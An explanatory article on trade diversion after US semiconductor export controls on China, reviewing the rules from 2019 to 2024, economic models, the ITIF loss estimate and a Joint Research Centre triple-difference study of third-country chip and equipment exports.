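# Trade diversion after chip export controls: do other suppliers replace the restricted sales?

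## Chip export controls and the suppliers they leave free

An export control forbids the sale of specified goods or technology to a country or buyer, or requires a government licence for it. The United States had used such rules against individual companies in China's chip industry before 2020, when it began applying them to buyers across the country. By the end of 2024 the rules covered the most powerful computer chips and many of the machines that chip factories need.

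Companies in other countries also sell the goods that US chip export controls restrict. Suppose a chip factory in Shanghai orders an American etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon wafers, and the US government refuses the licence. The factory then orders a similar machine from a Japanese company. The American company loses the sale, and the factory still makes its chips, though with some delay and perhaps lower quality. Studies of the same events have reached opposite results on how often this has happened since 2020 and for which goods.

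American planners worried from the start that other suppliers would replace the restricted sales, which analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called "backfilling". In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from early 2023, they judged that China alone would probably need decades to replace the machines that US companies could no longer sell, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They added that help might come even where no rival product yet existed. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of the product lines that Americans dominate because the research would cost billions and win little of the market. A ban on American sales would give them the Chinese market without American competition, which might be enough to pay for the research.

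Economists call a lawful shift of purchases to other countries' suppliers trade diversion. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, uses the term for countries that sell more to China because their goods fall outside US rules. Export-control officials use "diversion" to mean the illegal re-routing of goods to forbidden buyers. Matthew Axelrod, then the US official in charge of export enforcement, used the word in this sense in October 2022 when he warned of the "risk of diversion" of American technology. For example, a dealer in a third country might buy American processors and ship them to a blacklisted Chinese laboratory. In the Shanghai example, the American machine is never shipped and nobody breaks the law. The line between lawful and illegal diversion can move, however, because the United States claims authority over some goods that foreigners make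 abroad, so a Japanese sale that is lawful one year may need an American licence the next.

### Chips, machines and nodes

Phone makers and data centre operators buy finished chips, while chip factories buy chipmaking equipment, the machines that print, etch, coat, clean and inspect silicon wafers. A ban on finished chips hurts buyers once their stocks run low. Because the machines keep working for years, a ban on selling them has little effect on a country's current chip output but considerably limits what its factories can make later.

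The chip industry names its manufacturing generations, or nodes, by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mark newer generations with faster, more efficient chips. The US rules of October 2022 covered logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16/14 nm and below, where transistors no longer lie flat on the wafer. They also covered DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the memory cells sit) of 18 nm or less, and NAND flash, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes advanced chips as those below 7 nm, so it classes a 14 nm processor, which the US rules treat as advanced, as "mainstream".

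Some machines are useful only for advanced nodes, but many others serve both old and new production lines. CSIS gave the example of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which in 2022 had some factories making 14 nm chips and others making 28 nm and 55 nm chips. Under the October 2022 rules, the 14 nm factories could expect a refusal for any American machine, while the 28 nm factories could still buy general-purpose machines without a licence. One SMIC factory could therefore be barred from buying the same model of etcher that another could buy freely.

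### Who sells what

Exporters sell China different kinds of chips. Hayakawa found that the main American export to China is processors and the main South Korean one is memory, while Taiwan sells mostly chips in the customs category of "other" integrated circuits. As of 2019, only South Korea and Taiwan could manufacture chips below 10 nm. Taiwan is by far the largest of these sellers, with about 38 per cent of China's chip imports in 2024, according to Bonnet and colleagues. They also count Singapore among the major chip exporters and track its equipment shipments to China. Chips sold by US companies may also be made in one of these places. For example, Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), has its chips made in Taiwanese factories.

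Equipment production is spread differently across countries. US companies are the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of machine for etching, deposition (laying thin films on the wafer) and process control (measuring and inspecting it). Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, according to CSIS. These machines print the circuit pattern with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light or, in the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and its government stopped granting licences to export them to China in 2019. Japan, which Hayakawa ranks as the top exporter of equipment to China, is also strong in tools that handle light-sensitive coatings and in materials and chemicals that factories use.

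The October 2022 list named 11 types of advanced machine, and according to CSIS, none had a foreign substitute at the time. If so, buyers could switch suppliers immediately mainly for more ordinary machines, where American suppliers have rivals. For example, Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, sells etchers.

### The American measures from 2019 to 2024

The measures that trade studies follow began with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group, although some Chinese organisations had faced US licence requirements before 2019. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, placed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, the US list of foreign firms to which sales need a licence. It later added 46 more affiliates. The Department of Commerce (2019) said it aimed to keep foreign-owned firms from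 using American technology against US security or foreign policy interests. Huawei could still obtain some chips without a licence, because those that a Taiwanese factory made to its design could fall outside US rules. In May 2020 the bureau began requiring licences for certain foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, and in August 2020 it extended the requirement to chips that Huawei bought but had not designed.

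The first measure to cover a type of sale to all of China came in June 2020. It tightened licensing for high-technology goods with a military end use in China, Russia and Venezuela. It affected little of the chip trade, and Bonnet and colleagues match it to only one of the 13 customs categories of finished chips they study. In December 2020 the bureau put SMIC on the Entity List. According to Hayakawa, the listing's presumption of refusal applied only to items uniquely needed for production at 10 nm and below, including EUV machines.

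The next step, in August 2022, stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips to China, Hong Kong and Russia to prevent military uses, according to Bonnet and colleagues. It also set performance thresholds that would cover later chips of similar power. In an October 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred only to company-specific restrictions "in recent months" on certain AI chips.

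October 2022 was the turning point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) did several things at once:

- It required licences for advanced computing chips, and for computers that contain them, on their way to any buyer in China.
- It controlled the 11 types of advanced machine, and beyond those any item under US rules that the seller knew would go to a factory making advanced chips.
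- It restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, and it widened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.
- It barred American citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even where the goods involved were wholly foreign.

The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on Americans' work on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. The bureau would presume refusal of licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories in China owned by American or certain allied companies. The stated purpose was to stop China from buying or making chips that help it design weapons, including nuclear ones, modernise its armed forces and run mass surveillance. The bureau acknowledged that the chip control was unilateral and promised to replace it if an international control regime adopted the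 same one.

A year later, on 25 October 2023, the bureau published two updates. One added more machines to the controlled list. The other changed the performance limits for chips and, to make circumvention harder, extended the licence requirement to several more groups of countries. Bonnet and colleagues date measures by when they took effect and treat the two updates as a single wave in November 2023.

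The last package in the sequence appeared in December 2024. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports 140 additions to the Entity List and new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. The package also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor and is made largely by South Korean companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states a broader aim than before, which was to hold back China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. The bureau therefore aimed some of the new listings at Chinese equipment makers.

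Bonnet and colleagues date the memory controls and the roughly 140 listings to November 2023, but according to the government's text, both date from December 2024. The error matters less because their trade data stop in August 2024, before either measure existed, so neither could have caused the trade shifts in their data after the autumn 2023 update.

### How US rules reach a seller in Japan or Taiwan

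An American licence requirement normally applies to exports from the United States and to American goods anywhere in the world. Two further rules extend it to foreign-made goods.

Under the de minimis rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product bound for China is outside US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up 25 per cent or less of its value. For a few embargoed countries the limit is 10 per cent. A manufacturer slightly above the limit can get under it by replacing some American parts, which gives foreign companies a reason to design them out. For some goods the threshold is zero. One such provision covers a class of DUV lithography machines, but it does not apply where the exporting country has its own export controls on them, as Japan has had since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

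The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods that contain no American parts, because it depends on how they were made. It comes in several versions, each for a particular combination of goods and buyers. In general, a product falls under US law if it meets three conditions. It must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant in which some essential machine did. It must be of a listed type, and the seller must know, or have reason to know, that it is going to a covered country, firm or use. The seller may then need a licence. A powerful AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American etchers for a Chinese customer meets all three conditions. This version of the rule is hard to avoid because few chip factories operate without American tools.

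Machines were harder to control, because a Japanese or Dutch toolmaker may rely much less on American technology. By December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that the Chinese firms it worried about were still buying foreign-made tools, and it wrote two new versions of the rule for equipment. One covers the most sensitive machines sent to China, and the other covers a wider range sent to specially marked firms on the Entity List. Both apply to a machine if it is made with American technology or contains a chip from a plant that uses American tools. The bureau presumes that every chip comes from such a plant, so the wording covers practically any modern machine. By April 2026 the second version also covered machines sent to factories in China that make advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not their owners were on the list.

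Yet the bureau then exempted exports from a list of countries whose governments can control such machines themselves. The December 2024 list included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. So the two largest foreign suppliers of equipment stayed largely outside the new rules, and in the Shanghai example the Japanese government mostly decides whether the replacement machine may be exported.

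### Foreign availability

US law has long had a test for the problem the Shanghai factory poses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions. The target country must in fact be able to obtain the item, the item must come from a non-US source, it must be comparable in quality to the controlled item, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. For a group of countries that includes China, the quantity must be enough to meet the country's military needs. A company can submit evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the finding is positive, the government drops the control or grants the licence, unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. The President must then negotiate with the other suppliers' governments to close the gap.

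The test covers what a buyer could obtain, so it does not measure trade diversion, which depends on what the buyer bought. A foreign machine can be available but unsold, and a buyer can switch to a foreign machine that is too poor to pass the test.

U.S. export control law once gave foreign availability more weight. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the Export Administration Act, as amended in 1988, allowed unilateral national security controls only on items without foreign availability. The 2018 statute that replaced the Act, as now codified, addresses the issue in a statement of policy that unilateral controls on goods widely available abroad are generally less effective and that the government should limit their use.

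The four-part test remains in the regulations, but it applies only to controls imposed for national security reasons in the technical sense. The bureau based the October 2022 chip and equipment controls on "regional stability" instead, so the test, as worded, does not cover them. A similar test returned in December 2024 as part of licensing policy. For most of the specially marked Chinese firms, the bureau will consider an application case by case if a foreign machine that needs no American licence does the same job as the controlled one.

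## What economic models predict

A factory that export controls prevent from buying an American machine can buy a rival's machine, use something worse, or go without. In economic theory, prices determine how many buyers choose each option. When the controls take American machines off the market, some of the demand moves to the remaining sellers, and their prices rise until buyers want no more machines than those sellers will supply.

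Rivals pick up more of the lost sales if their machines do the same job well and they have spare capacity. A company with a full order book can raise its price but cannot ship more. A rival that relies on American parts or technology may need the same American licence, in which case the control blocks its sales too. Companies submit evidence on much the same points under the US foreign availability test in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules.

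Export controls usually cut supply at first and shift sales to other suppliers later. In the first months, a rival can sell only what its existing plant can make, but over several years it can expand and design products it lacked. It will invest only if it expects the control to last, because the American company would return once the control ended. A long control also gives Chinese toolmakers time to improve and the US government time to persuade its allies to adopt the same rule.

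### From customs unions to export bans

The term "trade diversion" comes from the study of customs unions, groups of countries that drop tariffs on each other's goods and keep a common tariff against everyone else. In *The Customs Union Issue* (1950), the economist Jacob Viner argued that such a union can make trade less efficient. Suppose a French company can buy steel from the United States for $100 a tonne or from Germany for $110, and France taxes both at 20 per cent. The company buys American steel, which costs $120 after tax. If France and Germany then form a union, German steel costs $110 and American steel still costs $120, so the company switches. It saves $10 a tonne, but the French treasury loses $20, and the steel now comes from the costlier producer. Viner called this trade diversion. He used "trade creation" for the opposite case, in which a union moves purchases from a costly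 domestic producer to a cheaper partner. In *Contextual History, Practitioner History, and Classic Status*, Oslington calls Viner's book the one undeniable classic in its field but says the economists who built on it consistently misread it.

An export control also pushes a buyer away from its preferred supplier, but the seller's government imposes the barrier. The buyer cannot get past a ban by paying more, and no government collects a tariff. Viner saw diversion as a drawback of customs unions because it moved production to a more expensive place. A government that bans exports wants the buyer's costs to rise, but it objects to diversion because its own companies lose the sale while the buyer still gets most of what it wanted.

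### A market with two suppliers

Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each, 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese one. The American company will supply any number at $5 million, which keeps the price there. For every $1 million increase in price, buyers want 10 fewer machines and the Japanese company, whose costs rise with output, offers 20 more. At a price of P million dollars, buyers therefore want 150 − 10P machines and the Japanese company offers 20P − 60. If the United States bans the American sales, the price rises to $7 million, where both quantities equal 80. The Japanese company then sells 40 more machines than before, replacing two-thirds of the 60 banned sales.

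If the two machines are perfect substitutes, all the demand shifts to the Japanese company. The price rises from $5 million to $7 million, where demand (150 − 10P) equals the Japanese company's supply (20P − 60) at 80 machines. The Japanese company gains 40 of the 60 sales that the restricted supplier loses. The diversion ratio is the sales that other suppliers gain because of a control divided by the sales that the restricted supplier loses, so here it is two-thirds. The factories buy 20 fewer machines and pay $2 million more for each one.

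Now suppose the Japanese machine can do only half of the jobs. The demand open to it is then 75 − 5P. At the old price, that demand was 50 machines, of which the Japanese company already sold 40, so it can compete for only 10 of the American sales. The price settles at $5.4 million and the Japanese company sells 48 machines, replacing 8 of the 60 lost sales. The factories have 52 fewer machines.

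The table adds two cases with perfect substitutes. In one, the Japanese company can make any number of machines at the old cost, and in the other, it cannot make any extra machines.

| Case | Price after the ban | Japanese machines sold | Share of lost American machines replaced | Japanese revenue gain as a share of American loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, unlimited capacity | $5 million | 100 | 100% | 100% |
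| Perfect substitutes, rising costs | $7 million | 80 | 67% | 120% |
| Perfect substitutes, no spare capacity | $11 million | 40 | 0% | 80% |
| Poor substitutes, rising costs | $5.4 million | 48 | 13% | 20% |

The American company loses $300 million of Chinese sales in every row, so its loss alone doesn't show how much the control hurt the buyer. The Japanese company's revenue can also be misleading. With no spare capacity, it sends no extra machines to China but earns $240 million more because the price has more than doubled.

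If the Japanese machines also needed American licences and Washington refused them, the factories would lose all 100 machines. The example also leaves out customers in other countries. A Japanese company with a full order book might supply China instead of a Korean customer. The American company could then sell to that customer, so the two suppliers would have swapped buyers.

### When rivals are not substitutes

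The example assumes that a Japanese machine replaces an American one at least some of the time and that extra output costs more to make, but neither has to be true. A production line needs both a lithography machine and an etcher, which economists call complements, so a factory that cannot get the etcher may also cancel its Dutch lithography machine. A supplier's costs may also fall as it sells more, for instance because it spreads its research spending over more machines. Sales won in China would then make it a stronger competitor everywhere.

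In *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations*, Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) model the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, allowing the price at which a country supplies a good to either rise or fall with volume. They infer which happens from where a third country's exports go. For example, if the United States taxes a Chinese product and Thailand then sells more of it to both the United States and the rest of the world, Thai goods are substitutes for Chinese ones and Thailand's supply price falls with volume.

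In a study of the US-China tariffs, third countries on average sold more of the taxed products to the United States and to the rest of the world, but their exports to China barely changed. The China result is the closest to the chip case, because China's tariffs put American sellers at a disadvantage there and other countries did not, on average, make up for this. The evidence is loose, since a tariff raises a product's price while a ban removes the product, and the study covers goods of every kind. Countries also differed widely. Their exports of taxed products grew by 6.4 per cent on average relative to untaxed ones, with a standard deviation across countries of 6.2 points. About three-quarters of the variation came from how each country responded, and most of the rest from which products it had specialised in. This casts doubt on any model that assumes every rival is equally able to replace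 American goods.

### A simulation with two grades of chip

Michael Funke and Adrian Wende (2023) model the chip controls themselves in *Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict*. They divide the world into the United States, China and everyone else. Each region has five industries: cutting-edge chips, lower-grade chips, other manufactured inputs, low-tech final goods and high-tech final goods. Prices and output in all of them adjust together, quarter by quarter. Every chip company sells its own variety. Buyers can easily replace one lower-grade variety with another, but cutting-edge varieties are hard to replace.

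Most trade models treat a barrier as a tariff, which raises the price of every variety but leaves them all on sale. Funke and Wende instead remove a fixed share of American varieties from the Chinese market and let the rest sell freely. This hurts Chinese buyers because the remaining chips cost more and some of the banned ones have no good replacement.

In this model, a US ban on half of its cutting-edge chip varieties lowers Chinese GDP by about 0.3 per cent, and a ban on 80 per cent lowers it by just over 0.6 per cent. If the rest of the world also bans 80 per cent of its varieties, the loss is almost 1.1 per cent in the year after the ban. The United States also loses, but less. A US ban alone therefore causes somewhat more than half the Chinese loss that a joint ban would. The difference between the two losses does not measure trade diversion, because a joint ban also removes chips that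 other countries were already selling to China.

The effects on industries better indicate who would support a ban. When only the United States acts, production of cutting-edge chips rises in the rest of the world and falls in the United States. When other countries join, their chip profits fall and some of their chip companies disappear, so their governments have a commercial reason to stay out. In China, makers of lower-grade chips earn more as some buyers turn to them, while the high-tech industries that need advanced chips shrink. American high-tech manufacturers gain because chips that can no longer go to China become cheaper at home.

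Funke and Wende also modelled a case in which the rest of the world taxes its chip exports to China at 400 per cent. The American side remains a ban because the US Constitution forbids export taxes. The tax makes each chip five times as expensive, so a buyer with a fixed budget buys 80 per cent fewer. China's GDP falls by about the same amount as under a joint ban. All the foreign varieties stay on sale, but China in effect pays the tax to foreign governments, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

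Some of these results follow directly from the model's assumptions. Other things being equal, a ban on 80 per cent of varieties cuts the industry's revenue from China by 80 per cent, because all chip companies in the model are equally productive and each makes one variety. Chinese buyers who lose an American chip may turn to a Taiwanese one, which is trade diversion, or to a weaker American chip that the rules still allow, which is not. Funke and Wende say that either can prevail, depending on the elasticities they assume, that is, on how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. The simulation is more useful for effects that no single assumption fixes, such as the gain to American high-tech manufacturers or the rough size of the loss to China's whole economy. These effects also depend on how much of the foreign supply the ban covers. In practice the foreign direct product rule reaches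 many advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the American controls of October 2022 probably fall between the unilateral case and the joint one.

### The ITIF estimate

In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Decoupling Risks*, by the analyst Trelysa Long. The paper estimates what American companies would lose if they could sell no chips at all to China. It presents this as a hypothetical and says that the actual controls are much narrower.

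The headline figure takes three numbers. The world chip market was worth $630.5 billion in 2024, China accounted for 24 per cent of it, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of Chinese demand. Multiplied together, these give $76.7 billion, which is the first-year loss. ITIF then divides the whole amount among other countries' companies:

| Companies from | First-year gain (billions) |
|---|---|
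| South Korea | $20.6 |
| European Union | $15.3 |
| Taiwan | $14.1 |
| Japan | $12.3 |
| Mainland China | $9.1 |
| Other countries | $5.3 |

ITIF divided the lost sales by taking each country's 2022 share of the world market for each type of chip, removing the United States, and scaling up the remaining shares to 100 per cent. This method makes the total gains equal the American loss, as in the first row of the two-supplier table, with perfect substitutes and unlimited capacity. Third countries gain 88 per cent of the lost sales, and Chinese companies gain the rest.

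South Korea gains the most because its companies dominate memory chips outside the United States, and $16.1 billion of its gain is in memory. To get that figure, ITIF assumes that American companies have the same 50.7 per cent share of the Chinese market in every type of chip, though it notes that the real share varies. If they sell China less memory than assumed and more of other chips, South Korea's gain shrinks, although the total loss stays the same.

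ITIF also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule. The rule is in force, so Taiwanese factories could not lawfully take over all the sales they gain in the model. Elsewhere in the report, ITIF says that companies in other countries would need significant time to catch up with American designs for advanced chips. This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which these companies replace every American sale in the first year.

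ITIF's milder scenarios scale the loss down. They assume that American companies lose 50 or 25 per cent of their Chinese revenue under a partial ban and 10 per cent, or $7.7 billion, under Entity List restrictions. Research spending and jobs fall in proportion. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of revenue on research in 2024, so a full ban would cut research spending by about $14 billion and eliminate more than 80,000 jobs in the industry. For later years, ITIF applies the recent growth rate of American sales to China, which raises the loss to $91.1 billion after ten years. It warns that by then Chinese companies in particular would gain from the missing American supply, but it assigns them 12 per cent of the lost sales in the tenth year, the same as in the first, because its model does not allow rivals to improve.

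ITIF concludes that the government should keep chip controls to a minimum. Its estimates are a fair guide to how much American revenue is exposed to a complete break with China, but they are of little use for judging trade diversion, and they leave out any security benefit the controls might have. Neither ITIF nor Funke and Wende model chipmaking equipment, for which Bonnet and colleagues found that exports from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after the American measures.

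## The Joint Research Centre study of third-country exports

In a March 2026 working paper, Bonnet and colleagues used trade records to compare exports to China before and after the American controls for the main countries that sell chips and chipmaking equipment. They found that American chip exports fell and other countries' equipment exports rose by about two-thirds, and they attribute both changes to the controls. However, American equipment exports did not measurably fall, so the rise in other countries' equipment exports may have had other causes.

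### The data

The study covers seven exporters: the United States, the EU counted as one unit, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The monthly export figures come mostly from UN Comtrade, the UN trade database, and run from January 2017 to August 2024, except for South Korea's, which end in December 2023, Singapore's in March 2024 and Taiwan's in June 2024. The figures measure dollar value, so an increase can reflect higher prices as well as more machines. Bonnet and colleagues treat Hong Kong and Macao as part of China.

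Customs offices sort goods by HS code, an international product number whose first six digits are the same in all countries. The study uses 32 six-digit codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for finished products and two for wafers and related chemicals. Some equipment codes cover general industrial goods such as vacuum pumps, filters and heat exchangers. Others are specific to the chip industry but very broad. Code 848620, for example, covers machines for making any kind of semiconductor device, so it includes both old etchers and the newest lithography scanners. The finished products are mostly chips, but they also include electrical switches, solar cells and LEDs.

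Bonnet and colleagues took their policy dates from Global Trade Alert, a database of government trade measures, where they found about 25 American measures on chip-related exports to China. They dropped every measure that only added named firms to the Entity List, because such a listing restricts sales only to those firms, while the customs data for each product code cover sales to the whole country. That left four waves of measures, none of which covered wafers. The June 2020 wave covered one chip code, and the August 2022 wave covered five. The October 2022 and November 2023 waves each covered 11 chip codes and five equipment codes.

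This selection has two drawbacks. A code counts as targeted even if the rules restrict only a few of the goods in it, so the estimates average controlled and uncontrolled products. The trade figures also include the effects of Entity List cases, which the regression does not account for. For instance, SMIC's listing in December 2020 could have changed what the company bought from American toolmakers almost two years before the study's first equipment wave.

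### Three comparisons in one equation

Exports to China can change for many reasons besides controls, so the study uses a triple difference. It compares exports before and after a control, to China and to other destinations, and of targeted and untargeted goods.

In an invented example, the EU's monthly exports of a targeted machine to China rise from $100 million to $180 million after the controls, while its exports of the same machine to other countries fall from $100 million to $90 million. Sales to China have doubled relative to sales elsewhere (1.8 ÷ 0.9). But China may be buying more of everything from the EU. If the EU's exports of untargeted goods to China rise by 20 per cent and stay flat elsewhere, the estimate must exclude that increase. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67, so the estimated effect of the controls is a 67 per cent increase in the EU's sales of the machine to China.

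The study does the same for all exporters, products and months together with this equation:

Y_odpt = β × (Post_t × China_d × Target_p) + λ_odp + μ_opt + ν_odt + ε_odpt

- Y_odpt is the value of exports from origin o to destination d of product p in month t.
- Post, China and Target are each 1 or 0. Their product is 1 only for a targeted good going to China after the control began, so β measures the effect of the control on those sales.
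- λ_odp is a fixed effect, a term that removes everything common to a group. This one removes whatever stays constant between one exporter and one destination for one product, such as a Japanese toolmaker's long-standing Chinese customers.
- μ_opt removes whatever affects an exporter's sales of a product everywhere in a given month, such as a new factory that raises output.
- ν_odt removes whatever affects all of an exporter's sales to one destination in a given month, such as a recession there.
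- ε_odpt is what remains unexplained.

Bonnet and colleagues could not control for each destination's changing demand for each product, such as a month in which Chinese factories wanted more etchers for reasons unrelated to US policy. This would require a term for every combination of destination, product and month, which would absorb the effect they wanted to measure, because "targeted goods going to China after the control" is itself such a combination. If Chinese subsidies raised demand for the machines that the rules targeted, β includes that increase.

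The method assumes that, without the controls, the gap between exports to China and exports to other destinations would have changed by the same proportion for targeted and untargeted goods. Olden and Møen (2020) show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that a triple difference needs only this one parallel trend. The two simpler comparisons inside it may both be biased, as long as the bias is the same in each.

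Bonnet and colleagues estimate the equation in three ways. Their preferred version, a Poisson regression, uses export values, keeps the months in which a country sold nothing, and gives large trade flows more weight. The second uses logarithms of exports, drops the zeros, and weights small and large flows equally. The third estimates only the chance that a country exports a product at all.

### American exports

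American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 per cent in the Poisson version and by 36 per cent in the logarithmic one. The Poisson estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a 39 per cent fall to no change. The chance of exporting at all did not change, so American sellers kept shipping most products but in smaller amounts.

US chip exports to China started to fall in the second half of 2021, a year before the August and October 2022 controls, while exports to the rest of the world held fairly steady. Weak Chinese demand or the earlier listings of Huawei and SMIC could explain some of the fall, and the regression would count any part that continued after August 2022 as an effect of the later controls.

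Customs figures also record many sales by American companies as other countries' exports. An Nvidia chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to China, for instance, appears as a Taiwanese export. A ban on such chips reduces the "third-country" figure and leaves the American one unchanged.

The study finds no American loss in equipment. The Poisson estimate is a 19 per cent rise and the logarithmic estimate a 10 per cent rise, but neither is statistically significant, meaning chance could easily produce a figure of that size. The Poisson interval runs from a 5 per cent fall to a 49 per cent rise, which makes a large decline relative to the comparison flows unlikely. When the researchers added Southeast Asia as a separate destination group, the estimated increase was 22 per cent and weakly significant.

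### Exports from the other six economies

Third-country equipment exports were 66.2 per cent higher than the Poisson model predicts without the controls, with a 95 per cent interval of 38 to 100 per cent. The coefficient β is 0.508 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a percentage as e^0.508 − 1. Bonnet and colleagues estimate the increase at roughly $11.45 billion compared with the annual average before the policy, which implies a starting level of about $17 billion a year.

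The logarithmic version gives a much smaller increase of 22.7 per cent. Because the Poisson version weights large flows more heavily, the difference suggests that the biggest trade relationships grew fastest. The chance that a third country exported a given type of equipment to China did not rise, so existing suppliers accounted for the growth.

The average hides large differences between countries. The table converts the study's Poisson coefficients into percentages.

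| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +139% | −8% (not significant) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weakly significant) |
| South Korea | +24% (not significant) | +17% (not significant) |
| Malaysia | +11% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
| Taiwan | −37.7% | −25.8% |

Taiwan is the exception in equipment. Bonnet and colleagues attribute its losses to its close ties with the American chip industry, which expose its companies to the foreign direct product rule and other US rules. They cannot check this directly because the regression estimates only the combined effect of US rules that apply abroad, which should reduce third-country exports, and Chinese buyers' search for new suppliers, which should increase them.

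Chip exports from the six economies together showed no clear average change, with an estimate of 0.2 per cent and an interval from about −12 to +14 per cent. This does not rule out replacement of the lost American sales, because these economies sell China far more chips than the United States does. An increase of a few per cent in their sales could replace the entire American loss, and the regression would probably not detect it. The only visible sign of new competition is a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of a third country selling a given type of chip to China.

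Most of the study's checks leave the equipment result in place. Extending the sample from 32 codes to all traded goods raises the estimate from 66 to 76 per cent, and treating Russia and other embargoed countries as separate targets changes the estimate by less than one percentage point. The estimate falls to 37 per cent when Bonnet and colleagues add a term for each destination's monthly demand for each four-digit product group, a heading that covers several six-digit codes. This compares a targeted code with untargeted codes under the same heading, which removes much of the growth in Chinese demand that the main equation leaves in. The coefficient drops from 0.508 to 0.313 but stays significant at the 1 per cent level.

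This stricter estimate, given in a footnote of the working paper, is probably the better of the two. It may still be too high, because Chinese demand could have grown faster for the targeted machines than for others in the same group.

### When the increase came

The first two waves covered only chips and had no clear effect on other countries' exports. The October 2022 wave raised their equipment exports by 28 per cent and the November 2023 wave by 74.2 per cent. The second increase probably compounds the first, which would put equipment exports after November 2023 about 123 per cent above what they would otherwise have been. Thirteen months at 28 per cent and ten at 123 per cent average 69 per cent, close to the overall figure of 66.

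Bonnet and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each month before and after a control began. Third-country equipment exports were 9 to 19 per cent lower than expected in the first three months, then close to or slightly above the expected level until the seventh. They were 95 per cent above that level in the eighth month and 156 per cent above it by the tenth. For machines first controlled in October 2022, the eighth month is June 2023.

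The monthly estimates average 0.20, or about 22 per cent, over the first eleven months of the control. The main regression, which also covers the following year of high sales, gives 66 per cent. The estimated effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on how many months the average includes.

The months before a control test the method, because a difference that appears before the control is a sign that something else caused it. Bonnet and colleagues write that none of the earlier months shows a significant difference for either kind of good. Their own figures show one for equipment eight months before the control, when exports were about 34 per cent above the level of the final month before it. One such result among nine could be chance. But the estimates for seven of the nine earlier months are positive, so the baseline month was rather low. Compared with the average of all the earlier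 months, exports in the first eleven months of the controls were only about 10 per cent higher. The low baseline can't explain the jump from the eighth month onwards, which is too large, so the result depends on that late increase.

Third-country chip exports followed the opposite course. They were 16 per cent higher in the month the controls began and 15 per cent higher the month after. By the eighth month they were 23 per cent lower, and by the tenth 36 per cent lower. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese production capacity was adjusting. Buyers may also have stocked up early and then drawn on those stocks, or the American rules on foreign-made chips may have taken time to reduce exports. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

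The monthly estimates have a further advantage over the 66 per cent figure. Strezhnev (2023), in *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption*, shows that an ordinary triple-difference regression can give wrong estimates when products come under a policy at different dates. If processors come under control in August 2022 and etchers in October, for example, the regression may use processors as a comparison for etchers, although the control on processors is already changing their sales to China. It then subtracts an effect of the policy as if it were the normal trend. The JRC regression removes an average effect for chips, but chip exports first rose and then fell, so one average describes them poorly.

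For the monthly estimates, Bonnet and colleagues used a method by Nagengast and Yotov (2025) that compares each product only with goods not yet under export controls. Nagengast and Yotov developed it to study trade agreements, and found that conventional estimates of their effects may be more than 50 per cent too low. The error may differ in direction or size for export controls.

### Re-routing through South-East Asia

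If American goods reached China through other countries, American exports to those countries should have risen. Bonnet and colleagues tested this for the ten South-East Asian countries in ASEAN, including Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam. American exports of chips and equipment to the group did not change significantly, and neither did exports to Singapore alone.

Equipment exports from the other six economies to ASEAN rose by 21 per cent in the sample without China and by 36 per cent in the sample with China, where the increase for China itself was 73 per cent. Some of the machines sent to ASEAN may have continued to China, in which case the main estimate is too low. They may equally have gone into new factories in Malaysia or Singapore. The study did not follow goods from South-East Asia to China, and Bonnet and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of violations.

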